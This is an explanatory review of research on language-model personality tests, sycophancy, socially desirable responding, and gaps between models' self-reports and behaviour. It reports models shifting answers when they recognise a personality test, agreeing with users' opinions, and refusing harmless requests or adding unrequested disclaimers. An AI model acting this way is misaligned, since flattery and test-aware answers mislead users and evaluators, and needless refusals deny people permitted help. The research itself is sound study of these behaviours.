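Post-training that makes models pleasant might also raise their approval of AI. A habit of giving the answer that makes a good impression could produce both enthusiasm for technology and concern for the environment, whereas simple cheerfulness doesn't fit the answers about climate change. Cho and Koshiyama compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that the skew rose in all four Llama pairs and fell in all five Qwen pairs. Because of the flaw in the formula, this shows that post-training affects how high a model's probabilities are overall, not that it makes models hopeful.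 Asking the same pairs the AGI questions would be a better test.

Bojić and colleagues also suggest a possible conflict of interest. They contrast GPT-4, from a company that wants to build AGI, with the less favourable Mixtral, which they describe as largely a community project. But Mistral AI made both Mixtral and Mistral 7B, and Mistral 7B scored almost the same as GPT-4. Bard, the least favourable model, came from Google, which is also pursuing AGI. Differences between developers' interests therefore explain little. An interest that all AI companies share could still raise every model's score, but this effect would not show up in a comparison between companies.

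Finally, the models' optimism might be justified, since they have learned from far more text about AI than most people have read. Consistent with this, PsyPost reports that Americans who were more familiar with technology were more positive about AI. But the futurists in Bojić and colleagues' study scored only 0.02 higher than the first university group, though they presumably knew more about AGI. Many of the survey's questions, such as how exciting AGI is, also have no correct answer. The number of AI degrees can be checked, and the models exaggerated it more than they did the numbers of other computing degrees, so greater knowledge can't fully explain their optimism.

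## Agreeableness and the pull of the flattering answer

Models may express approval of AI partly because they tend to give whichever answer makes a good impression. Researchers have studied this tendency most closely with personality tests, because people largely agree on what an attractive personality is.

Agreeableness is one of the Big Five personality traits, alongside openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. People who score high trust and help others, care about their feelings and avoid conflict. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026) gave a 44-item Big Five questionnaire to three OpenAI models, 20 times each. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 4.24 for agreeableness, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 4.27. The human average was 3.66, with a standard deviation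 of 0.72. GPT-5 therefore scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the human average, higher than roughly 80% of people if human scores are normally distributed.

### Agreeable, sycophantic or just agreeing

A high agreeableness score might mean that a model treats users considerately, but two response habits could also produce it. One is agreeing with statements regardless of their content. The other is socially desirable responding, which means choosing answers that make the respondent look good. Sycophancy is different because it depends on the user's opinion, which a questionnaire normally doesn't include.

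If a user shares a business plan and says they are proud of it, a sycophantic adviser praises the plan because the user likes it. An agreeable adviser might still kindly point out a serious flaw. An adviser who agrees with everything would accept both that the plan is ready and that it needs more work.

In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested whether agreeableness and sycophancy go together when a model plays a character. They had 13 small open models play 275 invented characters and rate each one on 40 agreeableness items. The models then replied in character to 4,950 prompts in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine models, the more agreeable characters agreed with users more often, with a correlation as high as 0.87 for Llama 3.1 8B. The other four showed no such link, and in one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, the correlation was −0.48.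 Another, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed every time regardless of character, which may be indiscriminate agreement rather than sycophancy.

These correlations compare characters within one model, so they are weak evidence about the ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B had a sycophancy score of 0.36 out of 1 as an ordinary assistant, but averaged only 0.05 when playing characters. Other researchers have found that post-training raises models' agreeableness scores, and that a model's own trait scores don't predict its sycophancy.

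### A statement and its reverse

If a model agrees that it is extraverted and also that it is introverted, its answers say little about extraversion. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, turned this check into a number. They reverse-scored the items against each trait and calculated

agree bias = average score on items for the traits − average score on reversed items

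Suppose a model answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 to both "extraverted" and "introverted". The second answer is reverse-scored to 2, and the agree bias is the difference between the two scores, which is also 2. A consistent respondent has a bias near 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything has a bias of 4.

About a million people averaged close to zero on a 50-item test. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of them, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5. Sühr and colleagues suggest that human feedback may have caused the bias, since the people who rate replies during training may prefer models that agree with them.

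More recent work shows that the bias can also run the other way. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave a 300-item Big Five test to 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and three Claude models. For each trait, they averaged a model's answers to statements for the trait (F) and against it (R), without reversing either. They then separated two quantities:

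trait = 3 + (F − R) / 2

response bias = (F + R) / 2 − 3

Suppose one model averages 4.5 on agreeable statements and 2.1 on disagreeable ones. Its trait score is 4.2 and its response bias is 0.3. A second model, with averages of 4.1 and 3.7, has a trait score of only 3.2 and a bias of 0.9. On a questionnaire containing only agreeable statements, the two models would score 4.5 and 4.1 and look much alike.

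By the same logic, F and R should correlate negatively across a group if its members differ mainly in agreeableness, and positively if they differ mainly in response bias. For agreeableness, the correlation was −0.69 among 20,993 people and +0.61 among the models. Meyer and colleagues calculate the share of the differences due to bias as (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation, which gives about 16% for people and 81% for models. On the other four traits, the models' share was higher, up to 90%.

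Some models favoured the high numbers and others the low ones, regardless of the statement. Meyer and colleagues therefore doubt that sycophancy or a simple habit of saying yes explains the pattern, but they don't know what does.

Their result undermines rankings of models by agreeableness, but it applies less clearly to the leading chatbots. Of the 56 models, 46 were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The ten commercial models were less biased, and their typical bias on agreeableness was no larger than the human median. The 81% describes differences between models, so a lean that all models share could still be real. However, most trait scores in this group were near the midpoint, so the high agreeableness of OpenAI's models may not be typical.

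### Higher scores on an obvious test

Reversed statements can't detect socially desirable responding. A respondent who wants to look good would agree that they respect others and deny that they insult people, and a genuinely agreeable person would give the same answers. Meyer and colleagues' formulas would count socially desirable responding as part of the trait.

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, were the first to clearly demonstrate this bias in language models. They split a 100-item Big Five test into batches of 1 to 20 questions and gave each batch in a new conversation. The more questions GPT-4 received at once, the more its answers described a socially desirable personality.

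| Trait | GPT-4's score, one question at a time | Score, 20 at a time | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

The average shift, ignoring direction, was 1.20 human standard deviations. A person who moved that far up from the average would score higher than about 88% of people.

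In a wider comparison, all eight models' scores shifted in the desirable direction. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, the shift was 1.06 standard deviations for GPT-4, 0.98 for Llama 3, 0.62 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.18 for Llama 2. Larger and newer models tended to shift more, although all of these models are now old.

Salecha and colleagues think the models adjust their answers when they recognise an evaluation. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test had about the same effect as asking five questions together, even when the prompt contained only one, so the length of the prompt can't be the whole explanation. A model might adjust its answers without any wish to impress, simply because it has learned how people tend to answer such tests.

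Indiscriminate agreement explains at most part of the shift. GPT-4's scores still shifted by 0.54 standard deviations when every item was reworded so that agreement meant less of the trait, compared with 1.15 when agreement always meant more of it.

A seemingly minor choice of method can thus change the personality a model appears to have. GPT-4's agreeableness score is 3.64 when it is asked one question at a time, almost equal to the human average of 3.66 that Sakai and colleagues used, but it is well above that average when the model is asked 20 at a time. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questionnaires.

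### Honest answers and flattering ones

Nobody knows how agreeable GPT-4 "really" is, so a shift between two sets of its answers doesn't show which set is more accurate. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, avoided this problem by inventing 50 people with known personalities. They drew each person's five trait levels at random, keeping the correlations between traits that psychologists find in real people. They then described those levels using adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit" or "extremely".

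Nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families played each persona. The persona had to answer as honestly as possible under the HONEST instruction and make a really good impression under the FAKE-GOOD instruction. Psychologists use the same pair of instructions to study faking in people.

For each model and trait, the researchers calculated

effect size = average change from HONEST to FAKE-GOOD / standard deviation of the changes

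They reversed the sign for neuroticism so that a positive number always means a more flattering score. If the 50 personas rise by 0.6 on average and the standard deviation of their changes is 0.4, the effect size is 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the same rise would give 3.0. The effect size therefore depends on how uniform the change is as well as how large, and it isn't comparable with Salecha and colleagues' human standard deviations.

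When the personas rated 60 statements one by one from 1 to 7, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted in the flattering direction. Every shift was statistically significant at the 1% level and similar in size to those in studies of people. The models were instructed to fake, so these shifts are unsurprising. The experiment is more useful as a test of the questionnaire, because it shows that ordinary ratings do little to prevent faking.

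### Taking away the flattering option

Okada and colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair were about different traits but were almost equally desirable. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated the desirability of every statement from 1 to 9, 30 times each. To check these ratings, the researchers had both models rate 100 adjectives in the same way, and the results correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings.

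The respondent sees two statements with similar desirability ratings and indicates on a seven-point scale which is more accurate and by how much. One pair sets "Treat all people equally" against "Complete tasks successfully", both rated 9.00. Another sets "Have a sharp tongue" (2.58) against "Retreat from others" (2.62). The widest gap in any pair was 0.18, so favouring either statement does very little to make a model look better. When statements are rated singly, a model can rate itself high on every virtue and low on every fault.

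Such answers are harder to score than ratings. The obvious method, giving a trait one point whenever the respondent prefers its statement, always produces 30 points from 30 pairs. A respondent can therefore gain points on one trait only by losing them on another, and the total is the same whether they have all the desirable traits or none of them.

Item response theory instead treats each answer as evidence about hidden trait levels, and estimates from the data how strongly each statement depends on its trait. For a pair, the model behind Okada and colleagues' scores is

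preference for the right-hand statement = (a₂ × t₂ − a₁ × t₁) / √2

where t₁ and t₂ are the person's levels on the left and right traits, with 0 as the average, and a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the two statements. A strength is negative if the statement goes against its trait. Further estimates convert the preference into a probability for each of the seven answers.

Suppose "Complete tasks successfully" is on the left with a strength of 1, and "Treat all people equally" is on the right with a strength of 2. A persona at +1 on both conscientiousness and agreeableness has a preference of (2 − 1) / √2 = 0.71 and leans towards equal treatment. A persona at −1 on both has a preference of −0.71 and leans towards completing tasks. Counting choices would give the conscientiousness point to the less conscientious persona. Item response theory can avoid this mistake by finding the trait levels that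 best fit all 30 answers together.

With the matched pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained statistically significant. The other 41 may not have been zero, because with only 50 personas a moderate shift could miss the researchers' strict threshold. Some models also kept a noticeable shift.

The format may hide some of the flattery rather than prevent it. In each of the 30 pairs, the statements describe either the attractive ends of their traits or the unattractive ends. If the two statements in the example had equal strengths, the personas at +1 and −1 would both have a preference of zero, and the pair could not distinguish them. A model told to look good shifts toward the attractive end of all five traits at once, and much of that shift cancels out within the pairs. Real differences between a persona with many virtues and one with few would also partly cancel out.

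The pairs were usually less accurate than ratings. Okada and colleagues measured accuracy as the correlation between the estimated and intended trait levels under the HONEST instruction. Most results from the pairs stayed above 0.50, the researchers' threshold for acceptable accuracy, but a correlation of 0.50 means the scores explain only a quarter of the variation in the intended traits. Part of the loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60. The researchers recommend ratings when nothing in the setting encourages flattering answers, and matched pairs for audits that might encourage them.

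### The case for the tests

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) is the most thorough defence of personality tests for models. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in December 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The researchers gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests, using 1,250 versions of the prompt. These versions combined 50 short biographies with different instructions and answer formats. The biographies contained everyday details, such as a fondness for mushroom ravioli.

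They required scores to be reliable and to pass three tests of validity. Scores for the same trait had to correlate across the two questionnaires. That correlation had to exceed the correlations between different traits by at least 0.40 on average. The scores also had to relate to other tests as they do in people. For example, more agreeable respondents had to report less aggression.

| Model | Correlation for the same trait | Lead over different traits |
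|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Llama 2 70B (base model) | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Base models failed, and larger post-trained models generally did better than smaller ones. In the large post-trained models, agreeableness was also negatively related to aggression, as expected.

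Even the good results could partly reflect flattering answers. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the average correlation between scores for different traits, ignoring sign, which was 0.42 for GPT-4o and 0.56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Serapio-García and colleagues describe the traits as only weakly correlated in people. Socially desirable responding could cause stronger correlations because it moves all the scores in the attractive direction together.

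The researchers also set traits by prompting the models with descriptions of a character, using adjectives such as "uncooperative" or "altruistic" from a list of 104 and adding qualifiers to create nine levels of each trait. When they changed one trait at a time, the scores of the largest models and GPT-4o moved by an average of at least 3 points out of a possible 4. The agreeableness score of the small Flan-PaLM 8B ranged from 2.37 to 4.12, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt set all five traits at once.

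Four models then wrote social media posts in character, and separate software estimated the personality expressed in the text. These estimates correlated with the test scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. This is good evidence that the questionnaire detects a personality set by a prompt, but weaker evidence about an ordinary assistant, because the same adjectives shaped both the test answers and the posts.

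Other work supports the claim that scores respond sensibly to prompts. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a long clinical questionnaire, and found that the scores of large post-trained models moved in the prompted direction at least 95% of the time. The MMPI's built-in check for inconsistent answers also identified models whose results were untrustworthy.

Sakai and colleagues found that prompting for high agreeableness increased cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma more than changing any other trait did. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate.

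In another condition, the researchers told each model its own earlier scores, and all three models cooperated more. If the scores had described how the models were already playing, repeating them should have made little difference.

### One model's characters and many models' defaults

Sühr and colleagues also had models play characters, but got much worse results. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered a 60-item Big Five test as 100 personas. When people take this test, their answers sort the items into five clear groups, one for each trait, with reversed items at the opposite end from the rest. None of the models' answers reproduced this structure, although GPT-4's showed limited signs of it.

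GPT-4 scored high on the usual measure of reliability, with an average Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.90, but a shared response bias can also raise alpha. Meyer and colleagues found the same problem across 29 personality and risk measures. Models answered most consistently on tests with few reversed items, and the consistency almost disappeared on balanced tests.

This criticism doesn't explain away Serapio-García and colleagues' results. Their main questionnaire has nearly equal numbers of ordinary and reversed items, so a habit of agreeing would make its scores less consistent. Sühr and colleagues themselves suggest that the longer test, or more capable models, could explain the better results.

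Serapio-García and colleagues compare many characters played by one model, whereas Meyer and colleagues compare many models in their default state. A model could play a hostile character convincingly on request even if response bias caused most of the difference between its default score and another model's. Meyer and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to people choosing between chatbots, because most users never assign a character.

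In *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, Serapio-García describes the method fairly modestly, as a framework for validating a given evaluation and testing how well it predicts behaviour. On that view, good results for GPT-4o don't validate the same questionnaire for GPT-5.

GPT-5's agreeableness score of 4.27 therefore remains hard to interpret. GPT-5 also scored above the human average for openness and conscientiousness and below it for neuroticism, as we would expect if it chose flattering answers, but its extraversion was slightly below average. Okada and colleagues' pairs would not resolve this, because they are weakest at detecting a profile that is desirable on every trait. Researchers would learn more by checking whether models with higher agreeableness scores treat users more considerately.

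## Whether a model's self-description predicts its behaviour

People's scores on personality tests weakly predict some of their behaviour. If the scores mean the same for language models, a model that rates itself as agreeable should be more accommodating in conversation, and one that rates itself as disciplined should take fewer risks. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions in *The Personality Illusion*, after measuring how post-training changes the scores.

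### What post-training does to the scores

Six open base models, and the assistants made from them, answered a Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, which is the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each answered every item 27 times, three times for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

The assistants scored higher than the base models on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism. The differences in extraversion and conscientiousness were too small to rule out chance. Han and colleagues tested the differences with a logistic regression that predicts from the trait scores whether a set of answers came from a base model or an assistant. The coefficient for openness was 1.48, so with the other traits held equal, an openness score one standard deviation higher multiplies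 the odds that the answers came from an assistant by e^1.48, or about 4.4. The same increase in agreeableness roughly doubles the odds, and the same increase in neuroticism lowers them by 70%. Han and colleagues describe the openness result as a rise of about 1.5 standard deviations, but the coefficient doesn't measure how much openness rose.

Post-training also reduced the variability of the answers, by 40% for the Big Five and 45% for self-regulation, although agreeableness on its own showed no clear change. The correlations between traits became more like those seen in people. In the assistants, self-regulation rose with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness and fell with neuroticism, while in the base models only the links with conscientiousness and agreeableness were clear.

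Post-training may cause these changes without giving a model a personality. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models choose almost evenly among survey options, which would put every trait near the midpoint. Any training that produces definite answers would then move the scores. A tendency to give socially desirable answers could also explain the more attractive profile and the closer links between traits. Tests of behaviour can help separate these explanations.

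### Four tasks from psychology

Han and colleagues gave four tasks to twelve assistants: the six small ones, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

The card task measures risk-taking with 32 face-down cards. Each good card adds points, while a bad card subtracts points and ends the game. Before the game starts, the model gives the number of cards it will turn over, and a higher number counts as more risk.

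The association test measures social bias. The model receives a list of words, such as "peace", "violence", "gentle" and "hostile", and writes "Black" or "White" after each one. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference.

The confidence test measures honesty. The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then receives the question and its answer again and gives a second rating. A model is overconfident if its first ratings exceed its accuracy, and inconsistent if its two ratings differ.

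The conformity test measures sycophancy. The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers the same dilemma again after a user gives the opposite answer and calls it more ethical. The score is the share of answers that change to match the user's.

The confidence test yields two measures, so five measures of behaviour can be compared with six trait scores, which makes 30 pairs. Research on people predicts the direction of the link for 28 of them. For example, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and people with strong self-regulation tend to stereotype less.

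For each model, the researchers calculated whether runs with a higher trait score also showed more of the behaviour. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, compared with about 5% expected by chance at the usual threshold. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the same direction as in humans, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The largest models did somewhat better. Counting all links, significant or not, the direction matched in 64% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, compared with 43–50% for the smaller Llama and Qwen models. The 95% intervals for Claude and GPT-4o included 50%, so their results could be luck, but the interval for Qwen3 did not. Qwen3 matched on 23 of 28 links, and chance alone would produce 23 or more matches about once in 2,000 attempts. That figure would hold only if the links were independent, and they aren't,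 because they share the same six trait scores.

### Giving the model a persona

Han and colleagues also tried to change the traits with instructions such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate." They used logistic regression again to test whether they could identify the runs with the persona from the questionnaire scores or from the behaviour.

The coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness therefore multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03. The sycophancy coefficient never exceeded 0.32 in any of the three styles of instruction the researchers tried. A disciplined persona likewise raised self-reported self-regulation but had no reliable effect on the card task.

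Other experiments did find effects on behaviour. In most of the models Shah and colleagues tested, more agreeable personas were also more sycophantic, and the models Sakai and colleagues tested cooperated more when prompted to be agreeable. Shah and colleagues' test resembles everyday flattery more than a yes-or-no verdict on a moral dilemma does. An agreeable persona may therefore change how a model responds to a user's opinions without changing its moral verdicts.

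*Can LLM "Self-Report"?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' self-reports of their personality with the impressions of people who talked to them. The two diverged, according to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026).

### Sexism, racism and moral advice

Jung and colleagues compared questionnaires with tasks that users might really set. They tested 17 models but left one out of this comparison because it did not follow the task instructions well enough.

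For sexism, each model completed a 22-item inventory and wrote 48 reference letters, half for women and half for men. The researchers counted stereotyped words in the letters, such as "leader" for men and "warm" for women. For racism, each model completed an eight-item scale and recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who differed only in being Black or white. The score was the difference in prosperity between the neighbourhoods recommended to Black users and those recommended to white users. For morality, each model completed a 30-item questionnaire and gave advice on 227 dilemmas, including whether to report a colleague's poor performance. GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the relevant moral value.

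Questionnaire scores correlated with one another as they do in people, with a correlation of 0.47 between sexism and racism. But no questionnaire score had more than a weak positive correlation with the matching behaviour. For sexism and racism the correlations were negative, so models with lower scores tended to show more bias in the task. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but wrote the most stereotyped letters.

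The evidence from the letters is fairly weak. On a scale where 1 means no stereotyping, all the models scored between 1.42 and 1.75. Repeated runs of one model typically varied by nearly 0.1, so the models' ranking is uncertain. The word list is also flawed because it counts "her" and "him" as stereotypically female words, but not "his". Since "her" is also the possessive, letters about women get extra points simply for using ordinary grammar.

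The neighbourhood scores separate the models much better, ranging from 0.01 for Gemma 3 1B to 3.21 for Qwen 2.5 72B. However, a small model may not have learned which parts of Chicago are prosperous, in which case it can't steer white users towards them. Jung and colleagues found that, within a model family, larger models tended to have lower racism scores on the questionnaire but larger gaps in their recommendations, so size may explain the negative correlation. Even so, anyone who used the questionnaire to choose a fair model would probably choose badly.

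### Stated values and chosen actions

*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tests whether models choose actions that fit their stated values. A language model wrote two actions, one that expresses a value and one that goes against it, for every combination of 12 countries, 11 topics such as health and religion, and 56 values from Schwartz's theory. This gave 14,784 actions. For example, one action that expresses social power is to choose the family's healthcare provider and make sure everyone complies.

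Seven models rated their agreement with each value and, separately, chose between the two actions. On the topic of health in Nigeria, GPT-4o-mini rejected social power as a value but chose the action that expressed it. Shen and colleagues measured how well the ratings matched the choices with an F1 score, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5-turbo lowest, at 0.18. Claude Sonnet 4 ranged from 0.31 for the Philippines to 0.50 for Germany and France. Several models scored lower for African and Asian countries than for North American and European ones.

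The F1 score makes the gap look larger than it is. GPT-4o-mini's action contradicted its stated value in only 15.5% of cases. The researchers coded rejecting a value as the outcome to detect, so the formula is

F1 = 2 × (rejected both times) / (2 × (rejected both times) + mismatches)

The F1 score leaves out cases where the model supports the value both times. Suppose a model supports 80 of 100 values both times, rejects five both times and contradicts itself on 15. Its answers match in 85% of cases, but its F1 score is 10 / 25 = 0.40. The 85% is too generous, though, because a model that supports almost everything in both tasks will usually give matching answers even if the two sets are unrelated.

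Some mismatches may also come from badly written actions, since human reviewers judged only 88% of a sample to be correct. Choosing between two written actions is also still a multiple-choice test, and Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise existing measurements of such gaps for relying heavily on forced choices. However, a similar gap appears in strategic games. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' answers to direct questions about their preferences suggested more concern for others and the environment than their choices in games did.

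### Preferences that do predict advice

In one setting, models' stated preferences predicted their advice almost perfectly. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) tested five frontier models from two unnamed developers. Each model stated its preference between every pair of 72 possible donation recipients. In separate conversations, it then advised a user which of two recipients to support.

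The rank correlation between preferences and advice was 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 recipients, the correlation was 0.80 to 0.91. The models also more often refused to give advice when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

Preferences had much less effect on the quality of the models' work. Slama and colleagues told each model that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were more accurate when they preferred the recipient, but the differences were tiny. One of these models scored 88.9% for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred. Of the other three models, one showed signs of the opposite effect and two showed no clear effect. On harder tasks involving web searches or computer security, preferences made no detectable difference,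 although this part of the study was too small to detect a slight effect.

The close match for advice is less surprising because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question. Acknowledging in the prompt that the decision was subjective may also have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. But the models gave the advice in a new conversation, so they weren't just repeating an answer in their context.

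### Asking about the behaviour itself

A broad trait is much less closely related to a specific behaviour than a preference is to advice on the same choice. Kocielnik and colleagues, largely the same team as Han and colleagues, note that correlations between the two rarely exceed 0.20 even in people. Asking people whether they intend to do something specific predicts their behaviour much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The team therefore asked 11 models about specific tasks, such as whether they intended to turn over cards carefully in a game, instead of whether they were cautious in general.

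The table gives the average correlations within each model. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

| Task | Questions and task in one conversation | In separate conversations | Match in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (honesty) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Conformity (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Cards (risk) | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
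| Association (bias) | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Within one conversation, the specific questions predicted behaviour on the first three tasks about as well as they do in people, with an average correlation of 0.40. Correlations for the Big Five were no higher than 0.07 on any of these tasks. But the questions themselves caused part of the 0.40 correlation, because they asked the model to evaluate a policy, such as avoiding losses, and models tended to adopt whatever policy they had just evaluated.

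For sycophancy, the link between self-description and behaviour disappeared when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link across the tasks as a whole. The correlation for Qwen 235B, the one exception in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. On the association test, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers, equally so in separate conversations.

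### Poor tasks and weak links

Some of the failures may come from the behavioural tasks. Suppose the card task has 31 good cards worth 10 points each and one bad card that loses 250. After *n* good cards, the next card is worth turning over only if 10 × (31 − *n*) is more than 250. A player who wants the most points should therefore stop at six or seven cards. Han and colleagues told the models to maximise their points, but they score 16 cards as moderate risk whatever the stakes. A model that turns over 16 cards in this example may be bad at arithmetic rather than willing to take risks.

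Unstable answers and behaviour also limit what any questionnaire can predict. On the card task, models' stated intentions correlated at only 0.23 between the two settings, and their behaviour at 0.41. If we treat these figures as reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.20 between intentions and behaviour would appear as about 0.06 (0.20 × √(0.23 × 0.41)). But instability can't be the whole explanation, because behaviour on the association test was almost perfectly stable and the Big Five still failed to predict it.

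Links between self-description and behaviour are weak in people, which explains why few of Han and colleagues' results were significant but explains their direction less well. With 27 runs, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be significant, so the study would miss most links as weak as those in people. A true correlation of 0.20 should still come out positive about 84% of the time, but for individual traits the direction matched in only 45–62% of cases. If noise had shrunk the correlation to 0.06, the direction should match about 62% of the time, so weak links and noisy measurements together could account for the traits near 62% but not for those near 45%.

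The design also limits what the 24% and 52% can show. Han and colleagues calculated each link within a single model, so the scores varied only with the prompt, the temperature and chance. They could test whether GPT-4o, for example, is more sycophantic in runs where it rates itself as more agreeable. Someone choosing a chatbot needs a comparison between models, to see whether those with high scores are more sycophantic than those with low scores, and these percentages don't provide one.

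### Newer models and a questionnaire made for them

Half of Han and colleagues' assistants had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and newer models have replaced the large ones. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each model answered 300 items 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

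The models then wrote 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary prompts. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies for the same five traits, and three language models rated all 2,500. The two sets of ratings agreed moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.51. The average correlation between the questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

Verbosity had the highest correlation between the questionnaire and people's ratings, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even this could be chance. Guardedness is a better test, because people's ratings of it were the most reliable of the five traits. Its correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

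The questionnaire's format might explain these results, though the use of old models or of questions borrowed from human psychology cannot. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of rated statements, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire, so the questionnaire may partly measure how a model responds to rating scales.

The results also depended on who rated the behaviour. For responsiveness, questionnaire scores correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. A study that relies on a language model to score behaviour could therefore find that self-reports predict behaviour when human readers would see little connection. Fish and colleagues, whose surveys did predict models' advice about risk, used a language model as the judge but also had people label replies.

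## Risk appetite in surveys, gambles and advice

Questionnaires about risk have predicted models' behaviour better than personality scores, which barely predicted it. Fish and colleagues found that a model's answers about risks such as skydiving and affairs help predict how boldly it advises users. Its choices in gambles with stated odds, a standard measure of risk appetite in economics, did not predict the advice.

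### The price of a gamble

The expected value of a gamble is its average payoff over many repetitions. A 1% chance of $10 million, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed payment that a person or model finds just as good as the gamble. The person or model is risk averse if the certainty equivalent is below the expected value, risk neutral if it is equal, and risk seeking if it is above.

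Fish and colleagues express the gap as a share of the expected value:

risk premium = (certainty equivalent − expected value) / expected value

Suppose a model takes a sure $30,000 instead of the gamble. Its certainty equivalent is then at most $30,000, so its premium is at most (30,000 − 100,000) / 100,000 = −0.7. The premium could be lower, because the model might also have accepted $5,000. A negative premium means caution in this study, whereas economists usually subtract the other way round and give cautious people a positive premium.

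Researchers find the certainty equivalent by keeping the gamble fixed and raising the sure payment step by step. If a model chooses the gamble over a sure $50,000 but takes a sure $60,000, its certainty equivalent is between those amounts and its premium is between −0.5 and −0.4.

A strongly negative premium is often sensible. A standard assumption in economics is that each doubling of a person's wealth is worth the same to them. Then someone with $50,000 would value the 1% chance of $10 million at only about $2,700, and the gamble would be worth $30,000 only to someone with about $1.4 million. A chatbot that always recommended the higher expected value would therefore give most users poor advice about large gambles.

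### Surveys, gambles and dilemmas

Fish and colleagues tested 54 models, released by six companies between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared them with 547 people from the United States and Britain.

The main survey was DOSPERT, a psychological questionnaire that lists 30 risky activities, such as speaking up for an unpopular opinion at work. Respondents rate how likely they would be to do each one on a scale from 1 to 7. The models also answered a second survey of 53 questions.

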